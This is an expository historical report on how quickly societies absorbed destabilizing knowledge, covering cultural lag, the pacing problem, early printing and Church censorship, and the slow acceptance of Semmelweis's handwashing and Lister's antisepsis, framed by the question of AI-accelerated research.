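# How fast societies have absorbed destabilizing scientific and technical knowledge, from printing to AI-accelerated research

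## What absorbing new knowledge means and how it can be timed

Destabilizing knowledge is a discovery or technique that undermines an existing authority, profession, market or security arrangement once others can use it. Absorption is the process by which a society comes to use such knowledge, trains people in it and sets workable rules for it. Scholars have argued for a century over how fast this happens. Lately they have debated whether research in which AI systems do much of the reasoning, coding, searching or proving will produce results faster than regulators, professions and the public can deal with them.

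The speed of absorption has varied widely, even within one profession. In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a surgical patient in front of other doctors. Surgeons in London and Paris had begun using it by mid-December, and within seven years nearly every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method in 1867, but surgeons disputed it for more than a decade. Gawande (2013), in *Slow Ideas*, an essay on why some medical innovations stall, writes that the method took a generation to become routine.

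What counts as destabilizing is partly a matter of taste. The engineer Braden Allenby, writing in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), holds that technology of any significance "tends to be profoundly destabilizing" and provokes opposition to the same degree. By that standard, nearly everything important would count. This report uses a narrower definition, which requires naming what the knowledge undermined. The textile machines that English weavers smashed in 1811 qualify because unskilled workers could run them, so the weavers' skill lost its market value. A discovery that its discoverer keeps secret does not qualify, though it could if it spread.

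### Four measures

No single date marks when a society has absorbed new knowledge, so timing it takes several measures. The adoption lag is the number of years between an invention and its first use in a given country, profession or organization. The first rule is the earliest restriction, binding or widely obeyed, made in response to the new knowledge. The lasting settlement is the first set of rules and institutions that survived for decades in roughly the same form. Professional uptake is the change in what practitioners learn and in what employers and licensing bodies require of them. Social uptake is the change in what the general public knows, uses and accepts.

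These don't always happen together. A country may adopt its first rule within months but not reach a settlement for a century, or it may have near-universal use with hardly any rules.

The measured delay depends on which actions count as a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the time governments take to respond to robots that run on general AI models into three intervals: the time until effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time until support reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as substantive responses, and they are not first rules either. Liu does count a formal regulatory review, but the first-rule measure does not, because a review alone restricts nobody. A voluntary pause that scientists keep counts as a first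 rule because it changes what they do, even though it is not enforceable.

Nobody can recognize a lasting settlement until long after it is made. Rules that a legislature passed in 2024 cannot have survived for decades by 2026, however good they are, so a blank in that column for a young technology is not evidence of failure. Survival does not prove quality either, since a settlement may last because it suits whoever was already in charge. Uptake seldom has a single date, so the accurate entry is usually a range of years with a statement of who had changed their practice by then.

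### Where the clock starts

A lag can be measured from publication, first demonstration or first practical use, and for ether the choice changes the result by years. Crawford Long, a country doctor in Georgia, removed a tumour from an etherized patient on 30 March 1842, four and a half years before Morton's demonstration, but published nothing about it until December 1849. Magruder (1917) assembled the dates in *Crawford Williamson Long and Ether* to argue Long's claim to priority. The table varies only the start date and keeps the end point at mid-December 1846, when surgeons in London and Paris had begun to use ether.

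| Start date | Event | Lag to use in London and Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Humphry Davy suggests another gas, nitrous oxide, for surgery | about 47 years |
| 30 March 1842 | Long's first operation with ether | 4 years and 8 months |
| 16 October 1846 | Morton's hospital demonstration | 2 months |
| 18 November 1846 | First printed report of the Boston operations | 4 weeks |
| December 1849 | Long's own first paper | minus 3 years |

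None of these figures is wrong, though the last is useless. The 47 years measure how long surgeons ignored a hint, and the four weeks measure how quickly news crossed the Atlantic once a medical journal had printed it. Someone could use the same story to show that societies used to be slow or that they used to be quick, so two lags are comparable only if both start from the same kind of event.

The end point of the adoption lag also depends on the city. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* gives 13 February 1847 as the earliest ether operation its author could find in New York City, and 19 July 1847 as the apparent first in Philadelphia. Counted from Morton's demonstration, the lag was two months in London, four in New York and nine in Philadelphia, so distance clearly did not determine the order.

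### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the delay its best-known name, cultural lag, in 1922. He distinguished material culture (tools, factories, goods) from adaptive culture (the laws, customs and institutions through which people live with those things). Material culture usually changes first, causing a period of maladjustment until adaptive culture catches up. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that he expected the problem to persist because each invention gives inventors more elements to combine. Inventions therefore tend to accumulate exponentially, while adjustments to them are seldom instantaneous. Allport's review *Social Change* (1924) uses the family as an example. The move from farm to factory unsettled it until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws developed.

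Ogburn tried to measure the lag between the rise of industrial accidents in the United States and the passage of laws to compensate injured workers without a lawsuit. Before machine industry, such accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. By 1870 about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. Ogburn applied a later death rate of roughly one per thousand a year and estimated 3,500 deaths in that year. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws starting sometime between 1850 and 1870. No state had one in force before 1910, and most of the industrial states had one by the end of 1915. That makes a lag of 45 to 65 years, which Ogburn described as about half a century.

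The end date of Ogburn's lag is a matter of record, but the start date, between 1850 and 1870, is a judgement about when the law *should* have changed. His own material shows that the law was already changing. Near the beginning of the railway age, an English court in 1837 and an American one in 1841 gave employers new defences against injured workers. Judges had responded to the new conditions fairly quickly, in the employers' favour. The British government responded more harshly to weavers who broke their machines, making machine-breaking punishable by death, according to the foreword to Marchant and colleagues' collection. Calling the decades before 1915 a lag takes one side, very probably the right one, in a dispute over who should pay for accidents, and treats the other side's long success as slowness.

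The main objection to cultural lag is that it assumes institutions should follow technology and that the observer knows where they should end up. Ogburn accepted that, with enough planning, institutions could adjust to a change before it came, but he thought this was rare.

It is also a mistake to treat every slow uptake as a failure. In *The spread of medical innovations*, Mercier replied to Gawande that caution can be sensible, and cited a review of ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which a substantial number of articles suggested that current medical practice was ineffective. In April 1847, an anonymous reviewer of *A Treatise on the Inhalation of the Vapour of Ether*, by a London dentist, already feared "a too indiscriminate adoption" of ether. Legal Evolution, a website on how new methods spread among lawyers, also separates how fast people adopt something from how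 much it is worth. The usable part of Ogburn's idea is measuring the delay, provided the measurement starts from an event rather than a value judgment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described a dilemma about when to change a technology. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become entrenched. Other machines, businesses and habits have grown up around its design, so changing it means changing all of them, which is slow and expensive.

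Critics object to the determinism in this dilemma. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, discusses it alongside the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. If that belief is false, both halves of the dilemma are weaker than they seem. Deborah Johnson argues in Marchant and colleagues' collection that designers and critics can still influence a technology while its development is fluid, because people are negotiating its form throughout. Workers' compensation laws are a fair counterexample to the claim that established technologies are hard to control. Factories had been entrenched for decades by 1910, yet forty-two of the forty-eight states had such laws in force by 1921. The laws changed who paid for injuries and did not redesign the machines, but they gave employers a reason to prevent accidents.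 In one group of iron and steel plants, accident frequency fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn gave the laws only part of the credit.

Late control was therefore possible, and it was fast once it began, but it came after forty years of injuries. Read this way, the dilemma describes the different drawbacks of acting early and acting late, and does not prove that control must fail. The makers of a first rule often have little information, while the makers of a lasting settlement usually face established interests, so the number of years between the two suggests how severe the dilemma was in a particular case.

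### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call their version the pacing problem. They argue that law and institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and other contributors set out this argument in the 2011 collection. It combines two claims that people often conflate. The first is that science and technology are speeding up, for which Marchant cites the growth of computing power and DNA sequencing. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have been slowing down. Marchant uses US air pollution law as an example of legislation that assumes conditions won't change. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to one particular ozone standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise ozone standards periodically. Any revision would make the requirements absurd.

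In his introduction to the collection, Andrew Askland argues against leaving the law until a technology is nearly ready for use, because lawmakers learn a subject more easily if they follow it from the start, and because a product's design may already be fixed by the time it arrives.

The popular form of the claim is weaker than the scholarly one. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes as saying that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The essay traces part of the worry to technological determinism. Also, twice as many transistors on a chip do not pose twice as many legal questions, and old law on fraud, contract or negligence already answers many of them. The size of the gap therefore can't be judged from a technology's exponential growth without counting the cases that existing law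 cannot handle. Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, reconsider the argument mainly for information and communication technologies, and their title rightly separates the two questions.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting rules entrenched incumbents, suppressed experiments and replaced long-standing principles with brittle special regimes. If Dickinson is right, a short wait for the first rule is a bad sign. A hasty rule that soon failed would appear in the two rule measures as an early first rule and a late settlement. David Rejeski, another contributor to the 2011 collection, would have law and technology develop together rather than race each other, with early warnings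 and quick learning from mistakes.

### Five cases and what they leave out

Printing, germ theory, nuclear fission, recombinant DNA (the laboratory joining of genetic material from different organisms) and the internet span more than five centuries. Printing weakened church and crown control of texts, germ theory challenged the beliefs and habits of doctors, and fission upset the military balance between states. Recombinant DNA undermined biologists' freedom to judge the safety of their own experiments, and the internet undercut businesses that relied on distributing information. Differences among the five help to explain how fast they were absorbed. The most obvious is whether users needed something scarce, since a bomb requires rare material and a website doesn't. All five left enough written records for historians to date the steps.

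They are still a biased sample, because they were chosen largely for their fame. Knowledge that a society absorbed quietly is rarely called an upheaval, and leaving it out makes the past look more turbulent than it was. Anaesthesia would probably have been left off the list for that reason. Knowledge that people ignored or suppressed is also missing, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. A year after Davy's suggestion, the chemist William Allen demonstrated the effects of nitrous oxide, including the loss of pain, to the eminent surgeon Astley Cooper in London, but Magruder records that nothing came of it. If nobody had returned to the idea in the 1840s, both the suggestion and the demonstration would have been forgotten, and there would be no lag to compute. If authorities suppressed a discovery completely, there may be no record of it at all.

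Nobody can say which of these biases is larger, so five cases cannot establish a typical lag. They can show what has been possible and how particular obstacles worked. Liu acknowledges that late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany are clear examples of rapid economic change meeting weak institutions, not the usual outcome. Economists have measured adoption across many technologies, which partly corrects for these biases, but there is no comparable survey of rules and settlements.

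The bias also distorts comparison with the present. People remember only the momentous discoveries of the past five centuries, but nobody has yet worked out which of the results that AI systems produced in 2025 and 2026 are important. Societies may absorb most of those results without noticing.

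## Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1710

Before about 1450, a European who wanted another copy of a book usually had to pay someone to write it out by hand. Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz avoided this by casting each letter as a separate piece of metal. A compositor arranged the letters into a page, the printer made as many copies as he had paper and buyers for, and the compositor then took the page apart to reuse the letters. Setting a page was no quicker than copying it once by hand, so printing saved time only from the second copy onward, and saved more with each additional copy.

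Book prices fell at different times in different places. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* mentions a Latin dictionary, printed in Mainz, that cost as much in 1465 as three scribes earned in a year. But during the 1470s, the price of printed books in Italy and Germany fell to about half that of handwritten ones.

Printing also made copies of a book identical, but people were slow to believe this. Church officials in Regensburg proofread every copy of a newly printed mass book in 1485 and thanked God when they all matched. Two years later, several people in Freising checked a new prayer book copy by copy, although checking one copy would have been enough.

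### The spread to 205 cities

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) combines three records of early printing and counts 205 cities that had a press by 1500, or 11 per cent of the historic cities in the same countries. Italy had 56 of these cities and England had three. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities had no press. Between 1450 and 1500, the price of books fell by two-thirds.

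Rules did little to slow the spread of printing, because it was a new occupation that guild regulations did not cover. Anyone with the skill and the money could start, but both were scarce. A full set of equipment cost what a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and good type required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony that printers kept secret. Most of the men who set up the early presses had trained with Gutenberg and his partners, or with their former apprentices. The first known printed instructions for casting type did not appear until 1540.

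That secret was the nearest thing early printing had to a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, funder or facility that users of the knowledge must go through and where rules can therefore be enforced. No ruler controlled it. The men who knew it were tradesmen who carried it from town to town, looking for a backer.

### Printing and city growth

Dittmar asked whether the press made cities more prosperous. Income figures by city don't exist for the period, so he used population growth instead. This is a reasonable substitute because deaths outnumbered births in early modern towns, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants.

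The main finding is that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Estimates vary considerably by method. A regression on 495 cities that controls for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions gives printing cities a growth advantage of about 20 percentage points over the century. These cities had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, when most of them had no press or had only just acquired one.

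Printers might still have picked towns that were about to boom. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a city got a press but does not otherwise affect its later growth. Printing spread from Mainz as trained printers left, so nearer cities tended to get it earlier. Before Gutenberg, closeness to Mainz had no significant connection with growth or with having a university. Using only the differences in adoption that distance explains raises the estimated advantage to 78 percentage points. As a check, Dittmar also tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg and found no such result.

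The 78-point estimate is the less certain end of the range because it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. In a panel of 202 cities with complete population records, the advantage was huge among ports, only sixteen of which had an early press, and small and statistically insignificant everywhere else. Dittmar attributes the advantage to print teaching people to trade. The first known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, was a commercial arithmetic for young men going into business, and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals over the next seventy years. His explanation fits the ports well, but it fits less well with the view of the economic historians Gregory Clark and Joel Mokyr, who see little effect of printing on the productivity of whole economies. However, a gain confined to a few trading cities could easily disappear in a national average.

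### A manual for witch-hunters

Cheap copying spread harmful books just as well. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that presented witchcraft as a satanic conspiracy and told magistrates how to investigate, interrogate and convict its members. It allowed torture and hearsay, which courts ordinarily restricted. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

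Belief in witches was much older than the press, so belief alone does not explain why large-scale witch-hunting began when it did. Sociologists have tested the book's role using records for 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1679. About a quarter of these cities held at least one witch trial. When the number of editions of the book published in the previous ten years rose from about 1.1 to 2.8, the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by 30 per cent, though the odds in any single year were small to begin with.

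This is modest evidence that the *Malleus* contributed to witch trials. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so it can't separate the book's effect from that of anything else that changed across the region in that decade. Cities' distance from the places of publication does vary, but it showed no relationship with trials. That may be because books travel, but it means the case for print depends on timing.

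The evidence that cities copied one another is better. A city was more likely to begin witch trials if nearby places had recently held them, or if it had many trading partners. A rise of one standard deviation in how well connected a city's trading partners were was associated with roughly thirteen times the odds of beginning trials, though this estimate changes a lot depending on which other measures are in the model. Officials learned from each other in person as well as from books. A Ravensburg chaplain who had worked with Kramer on a trial there in 1484 moved to a better post in a nearby town and used it to promote a much larger hunt.

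Some rival explanations had less support. Reconstructed temperatures and rainfall did not support the idea that people blamed witches for failed harvests. Direct exposure to fighting between Catholics and Protestants raised a city's odds of holding a trial, but nearby battles lowered them. The evidence on weak government was mixed. Self-governing imperial cities had nearly six times the odds of other cities, while cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run by merchants, had odds 82 per cent lower. Printers may also have published the *Malleus* because buyers already wanted to hunt witches, but only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those held none after 1489.

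### Church rules from 1479 to 1564

In 1470 the humanist bishop Niccolò Perotti made the first known call to censor the press. His complaint was about careless editions of ancient authors, not heresy, and he proposed that the pope have books checked before they were printed.

Controls on content followed in 1479, when Pope Sixtus IV authorized the rector of the University of Cologne to penalize people who printed or sold heretical books, according to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), a history and statistical study of Catholic censorship. This rule preceded the better-known edict of Berthold of Henneberg, Archbishop of Mainz, which was the first censorship edict for a whole archdiocese. Berthold issued it on 22 March 1485 and confirmed it on 4 January 1486, so both years appear in histories. He forbade anyone to translate a work into German, or to sell such a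 translation, until scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had approved it, on pain of excommunication, confiscation and a fine. Berthold argued that German was too poor a language for theology and that unlearned readers would misunderstand Scripture.

Berthold's edict claimed something like a copyright in the Scriptures, with the Church as the authors' heir. Kawohl points out that it names no banned books. The Bishop of Würzburg had the edict printed within six weeks and ordered his clergy to announce it from the pulpit. Even so, the edict didn't work very well. A printer in Augsburg, which was in Berthold's province, published German bibles in 1487 and 1490.

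Pope Innocent VIII issued the first general papal regulation of printing in a bull. The British Library's catalogue of fifteenth-century printing (ISTC) dates it to 17 November 1487 in the entry *Bulla 17 Nov. 1487 "Inter multiplices nostrae sollicitudinis curas"*. In 1501, Alexander VI issued another bull beginning *Inter multiplices*, which is easily confused with the first. It gave bishops and inquisitors in four German church provinces the job of stopping forbidden books.

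A rule for the whole Church followed on 4 May 1515, in the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*. In it, Pope Leo X praised printing for making learning affordable but required every book in every diocese to be approved before printing. The bishop, or an expert he appointed, had to examine the text with the local inquisitor, and they had to sign their approval "freely and without delay". A printer who ignored the rule faced excommunication, a year's suspension from the trade, a fine of 100 ducats and the burning of the books.

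Martin Luther's attack on the Church began two years later. His pamphlets, in German, made him the first best-selling author, and the council's system of approvals did not stop them. In a 2014 study that Becker and colleagues cite, the economist Jared Rubin found that the Reformation won over early printing cities significantly more often than cities that still had no press in 1500. Becker and colleagues also mention an older comparison with the movement of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer whom the Church burned in 1415, which failed partly because it lacked a means of spreading its ideas. Both findings fit the view that the press helped Luther, but they don't establish that it was the cause, since towns that attracted printers also had more merchants, students and readers.

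Approving books one at a time had failed, so the authorities turned to lists of banned books. The University of Paris published a formal list in 1544, and Louvain followed in 1546. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers, booksellers and many scholars objected. In 1564, a commission set up after the Council of Trent replaced the 1559 Index with a revised list and ten general rules. The Church kept publishing editions of the Index until 1948.

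### How well the Index worked

Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 condemned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed before 1651. They compared condemned authors with others in the same cities, in the decades before and after each list of condemned authors came out. Within 500 kilometres of Paris, the chance that a condemned author got into print in a given city and decade was 2.3 per cent before 1544 and fell by about two-thirds afterwards. For most of the lists, the two groups had followed similar trends before the list came out, which makes it more likely that the list caused the fall.

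The Roman Index of 1559 had a less certain effect. Condemned authors appeared in fewer places, but this estimate is statistically significant only at a loose threshold, and the number of editions shows no clear drop. Spain's own lists also had little effect, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades and little was left to suppress.

Censorship weakened with distance and across borders. The Munich Index of 1582 cut the printing of condemned authors inside Bavaria but had no measurable effect outside it. Lists of banned books drawn up by Paris theologians drove business to Lyon and Holland, where the theologians couldn't enforce them. In the Protestant cities of the Empire, books by authors the Church condemned made up around 60 per cent of output at the start of the Reformation and stayed near that level until 1550.

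These results probably overstate the success a little. Printers of banned books often left their names off or gave a false city, so a catalogue based on title pages misplaces some of those editions. The researchers also had to treat every listed author as completely banned, although the Church had banned all the works of only about 65 per cent of them.

A fall in printing doesn't show what happened to learning. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2022) examines this using data on scholars at Italian universities and academies. Between 1470 and 1539, the median published scholar had 60 publications in Italy and 50 in Europe as a whole, counting every later edition. Between 1680 and 1749, the median was 20 in Italy and 44 in Europe. The Church may not have caused Italy's decline, which historians also blame on restrictive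 guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic.

To separate these causes, they built a model in which each generation of authors learns from the books the last one left. Books are either acceptable to the Church or not, and printers choose which kind to produce. If the Church removes some of the unacceptable books, the next generation has fewer to learn from and writes fewer and weaker ones, so printers shift towards acceptable books. In the model, banning 19 per cent of unacceptable books is enough to reduce the share of authors who write them from 51 per cent to 24 per cent over two centuries. Censorship lowers the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 34 per cent, and falling incomes lower it by another 9 per cent. The percentage loss in actual publications is larger, because the measure is a logarithm. For example, a 34 per cent drop from a natural logarithm of 4 means going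 from about 55 publications to about 14.

In the model, about half of the loss comes from talented people moving to safe subjects rather than from missing books. That is plausible, and a count of banned titles would miss it. But the 34 per cent is a calculation about a hypothetical Italy without censorship, and the model includes the guilds and Atlantic trade only through their effect on incomes. It would not be safe to treat the figure as a measurement like the fall in printing after 1544.

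### Licensing and copyright in England

After breaking with Rome, Henry VIII prohibited the printing of books without a prior licence. *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (Deazley 2008) describes the proclamation. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. The charter gave the company the exclusive right to print in England, except that printers who held a royal patent could also print.

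Historians disagree about why Mary I granted the Stationers' Company its charter in 1557. The traditional reading, based on the preamble's complaint about seditious and heretical books, is that she gave the printers a monopoly in return for policing the press. Deazley (2008) doubts this in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. The guild had already asked for a charter in 1542, for its own commercial reasons. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the document in 1559 without removing its promise to defend Catholic doctrine. She also ordered church officials to license books, but only 3 per cent of the titles in the company's register had their approval in the 1560s, rising to 42 per cent in the 1580s. When the crown was determined to suppress a book, it used a proclamation or a treason law. Deazley's reading seems better because it explains the few early approvals in the register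 as well as the preamble.

The company did enforce its members' property rights. A member who entered a title in the register gained the sole right to print it, with no time limit. Authors were not members and could not hold the right.

Parliament put licensing and the privileges of the Stationers' Company into a statute in 1662 and let it lapse in 1695. Members complained mostly about the monopoly and the licensers' behaviour, and few argued for a free press on principle. Books no longer needed approval before publication, but the government could still prosecute their authors for seditious libel. The Stationers lost the legal backing for their register and spent years asking for it back.

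The Statute of Anne, which took effect in April 1710, was the first copyright statute. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the right from the author, 14 years of exclusive printing, and another 14 if the author was still alive when the first term ended. Books already in print got 21 years. The act did not require anyone to approve a book's contents. Until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774, London booksellers continued to claim that an older, perpetual right survived alongside the statute.

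### The Ottoman delay

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born official, to print books in Turkish, which then used Arabic script. The first appeared in 1729. Jewish refugees from Spain had been printing in Hebrew in Istanbul since about 1500, and Armenian and Greek presses followed, so the long delay was in printing by and for Muslims.

The oldest explanation for the slow adoption of printing in the Ottoman Empire is that sultans banned it. European writers reported that sultans had outlawed printing in 1485 and 1515, but a blanket ban is hard to believe because no text of either decree is known, and in 1588 Murad III protected merchants who imported printed Arabic books from Europe.

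Another explanation is that sultans relied on religious scholars to declare their rule legitimate, and those scholars' standing depended on their control of learning. Scribes also had incomes to protect. The 1727 permission to print excluded religious books, as one would expect if the sultan had to keep the scholars content.

Others think there were too few buyers. Literacy was low, scribes were plentiful, and a printer of Arabic script needed several hundred pieces of type because letters change shape with their position in a word. Müteferrika's press issued only seventeen titles by 1742, which suggests earlier printers would have struggled too. The two explanations are compatible, since a ruler has little reason to offend powerful scholars for a product few people want.

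### The four measures for printing

The table's starting date is about 1450, when Gutenberg had a press working in Mainz. Uptake by professions and uptake by the public are in separate rows because the two groups adopted print differently.

| Measure | Event | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, early printing cities | 1476, the average date of their first press | 26 |
| Adoption lag, Ottoman Muslims | 1727, permission to print in Turkish | 277 |
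| First rule on content | 1479, penalties at Cologne | 29 |
| Lasting settlement, Catholic Church | 1564, the revised Index | 114 |
| Lasting settlement, England | 1710, the Statute of Anne | 260 |
| Professional uptake, merchants | 1478 to 1550, printed arithmetics and manuals | 28 to 100 |
| Social uptake, townspeople | by 1500, book prices down by two-thirds | 50, but incomplete |

The 26-year average understates how long printing took to spread, because it leaves out every city that had no press by 1500. The two settlements also differ in subject, since the Index governed what Catholics could read, while the Statute of Anne governed who could profit from a book and left its contents to the courts.

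Social uptake is harder to date than the other entries. Dittmar describes town schools starting to use printed grammars and middle-class families coming to expect their children to attend. Away from the printing cities, readers depended on travelling pedlars. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. In the early 1500s, Thomas Platter, a penniless boy who later became a printer, attended a school where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room and nobody had a printed book.

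## Germ theory in hospitals and cities, 1847 to the 1930s

For most of the nineteenth century, doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, foul air that they thought came from filth and rotting matter. Poczai and Karvalics (2022), in *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing*, trace the idea to Galen, a physician of the Roman Empire. They report that some scholars still believed in miasma near the century's end and thought it could even make people fat.

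Miasma theory was reasonable, since filthy districts did have more disease, and towns that cleared away their sewage because it stank often became healthier. But doctors who accepted it had a reason to ventilate wards but not to wash their hands.

Germ theory, the claim that particular microorganisms cause particular diseases, replaced miasma theory over about half a century. Ignaz Semmelweis showed in Vienna in 1847 that washing hands in chlorine prevented deaths after childbirth. John Snow, a London doctor, argued from 1849 that cholera spread through water contaminated with sewage. Around 1860 the French chemist Louis Pasteur showed that living microorganisms cause fermentation and decay, and Joseph Lister applied this to surgical wounds from 1865. Robert Koch, a German doctor, proved in 1876 that a bacterium causes anthrax, then developed ways to identify and trace bacteria. Handwashing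 and clean water therefore came before the theory that explained them, and in 1850 anyone who recommended either had only death counts as evidence.

### Semmelweis's wards

Semmelweis, a Hungarian, became an assistant at the Vienna Maternity Hospital, by far the largest in the world, in 1846. The hospital had two clinics, one for training medical students and one for training midwives, and assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. Between 1840 and 1846, 98 women per thousand births died in the students' clinic and 36 in the midwives'. Nearly all of them died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. The medical historian Irvine Loudon gives these figures in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*.

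Students began the day by dissecting women who had died, then examined women in labour with unwashed hands. Pupil midwives did no dissections. In March 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying matter from corpses to patients. From mid-May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the ward.

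In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) corrected discrepancies in Semmelweis's published tables and recalculated the death rate in the students' clinic.

| Period | Women admitted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
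| May 1847, washing starts mid-month | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

Deaths fell by more than half in the winter of 1846, before anyone washed their hands, which is awkward for Semmelweis. His explanation was that Dr Breit, the assistant who replaced him that winter, seldom did autopsies, and the death rate did jump again when Semmelweis returned in late March. This explanation fits his theory well, but he gave it only after the events.

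In 1848, the only full year of washing under Semmelweis, both clinics lost 1.3 per cent of their patients. Stang and colleagues checked whether the hospital could have produced the fall in deaths by moving sick women to other wards, where their deaths would not count. It had done this during bad spells before 1847, so the early death rates are too low. Transfers could account for the improvement in 1848 only if 360 transferred women had died, eight times the number who died in the clinic, and Semmelweis recorded that such transfers had stopped. Healthier women also tried to avoid the students' clinic because of its reputation, which would explain part of the original difference in death rates between the clinics but not why that difference disappeared.

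Semmelweis's colleagues saw much weaker evidence than this. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced the first results in late 1847, when they covered only seven months. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that the early announcement hurt Semmelweis. The death rate in those months averaged 3.0 per cent in the students' clinic and 1.0 per cent in the midwives'. The students' clinic had the higher rate partly because staff had examined a woman with an infected tumour and then examined other patients without washing again.

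A Professor Levy in Copenhagen replied that there was too little matter under a doctor's fingernails to kill anyone and that the figures were fluctuating by chance. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, also attributed the fluctuations to chance. This was easy to believe because the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from under 1 per cent to over 22 per cent in 1841.

Semmelweis left the clinic in March 1849, and by 1854 its death rate was back to 9.1 per cent. Lynøe and colleagues blame half-hearted washing under his successors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the students' lapses don't account for deaths among the midwives' patients. Loudon's figures for 1848 to 1859 show 36 deaths per thousand deliveries in the students' clinic and 31 in the midwives', both far above their 1848 levels.

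Semmelweis waited until 1860 to publish his full account, a book of more than 500 pages, many of them attacks on his critics. Loudon judges that Semmelweis's work had very little effect on obstetrics. Lister had established his own method long before he heard of Semmelweis.

### Lister's figures

Lister was professor of surgery at Glasgow when he read Pasteur. He had also read that the city of Carlisle used carbolic acid to remove the smell of its sewage, and according to Gawande, he reasoned that the acid was destroying germs. In August 1865 he tried it on a compound fracture, an injury in which the skin over the broken bone is torn and infection is likely. His first articles, published in *The Lancet* in 1867, described eleven such patients, two of whom died.

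Lister published no comparison of death rates until 1870. Before he used carbolic acid, 16 of his 35 amputation patients had died (46 per cent), and afterwards 6 of 40 did (15 per cent). He admitted that the numbers were too small for a satisfactory comparison, but luck is an unlikely explanation. Lynøe and colleagues calculate that if the treatment had made no difference, a gap this wide would appear about once in 200 times.

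Lister's choice of years is a bigger problem. Ulrich Tröhler's 2014 study for the James Lind Library compares Lister's arm amputations with those in the whole Glasgow Royal Infirmary, using rates that the historian David Hamilton calculated from the infirmary's records. Tröhler gives two figures for the infirmary in 1864.

| Year | Death rate, whole infirmary | Lister's patients | Death rate, Lister's patients |
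|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 15% or 25% | 7 | 57% |
| 1865 | 9% | not given | not given |
| 1866 | 35% | 5 | 60% |
| 1867 | 60% | 3 | 0% |
| 1868 | 59% | 3 | 0% |
| 1869 | 34% | 6 | 17% |

Lister left out 1865 because, he said, the hospital's records for that year were imperfect. It was the infirmary's best year of the six, and Tröhler suspects a pretext. Lister also began his count in 1864, although he had run his wards since 1861. Across the infirmary, the death rate for these operations had been no higher than 30 per cent around 1845, 65 to 75 per cent in the worst years of the mid-1850s, 50 per cent in 1862 and 12 per cent in 1863. Infections spread through hospitals and then subsided, so any treatment that a surgeon introduced at a peak would soon have looked successful.

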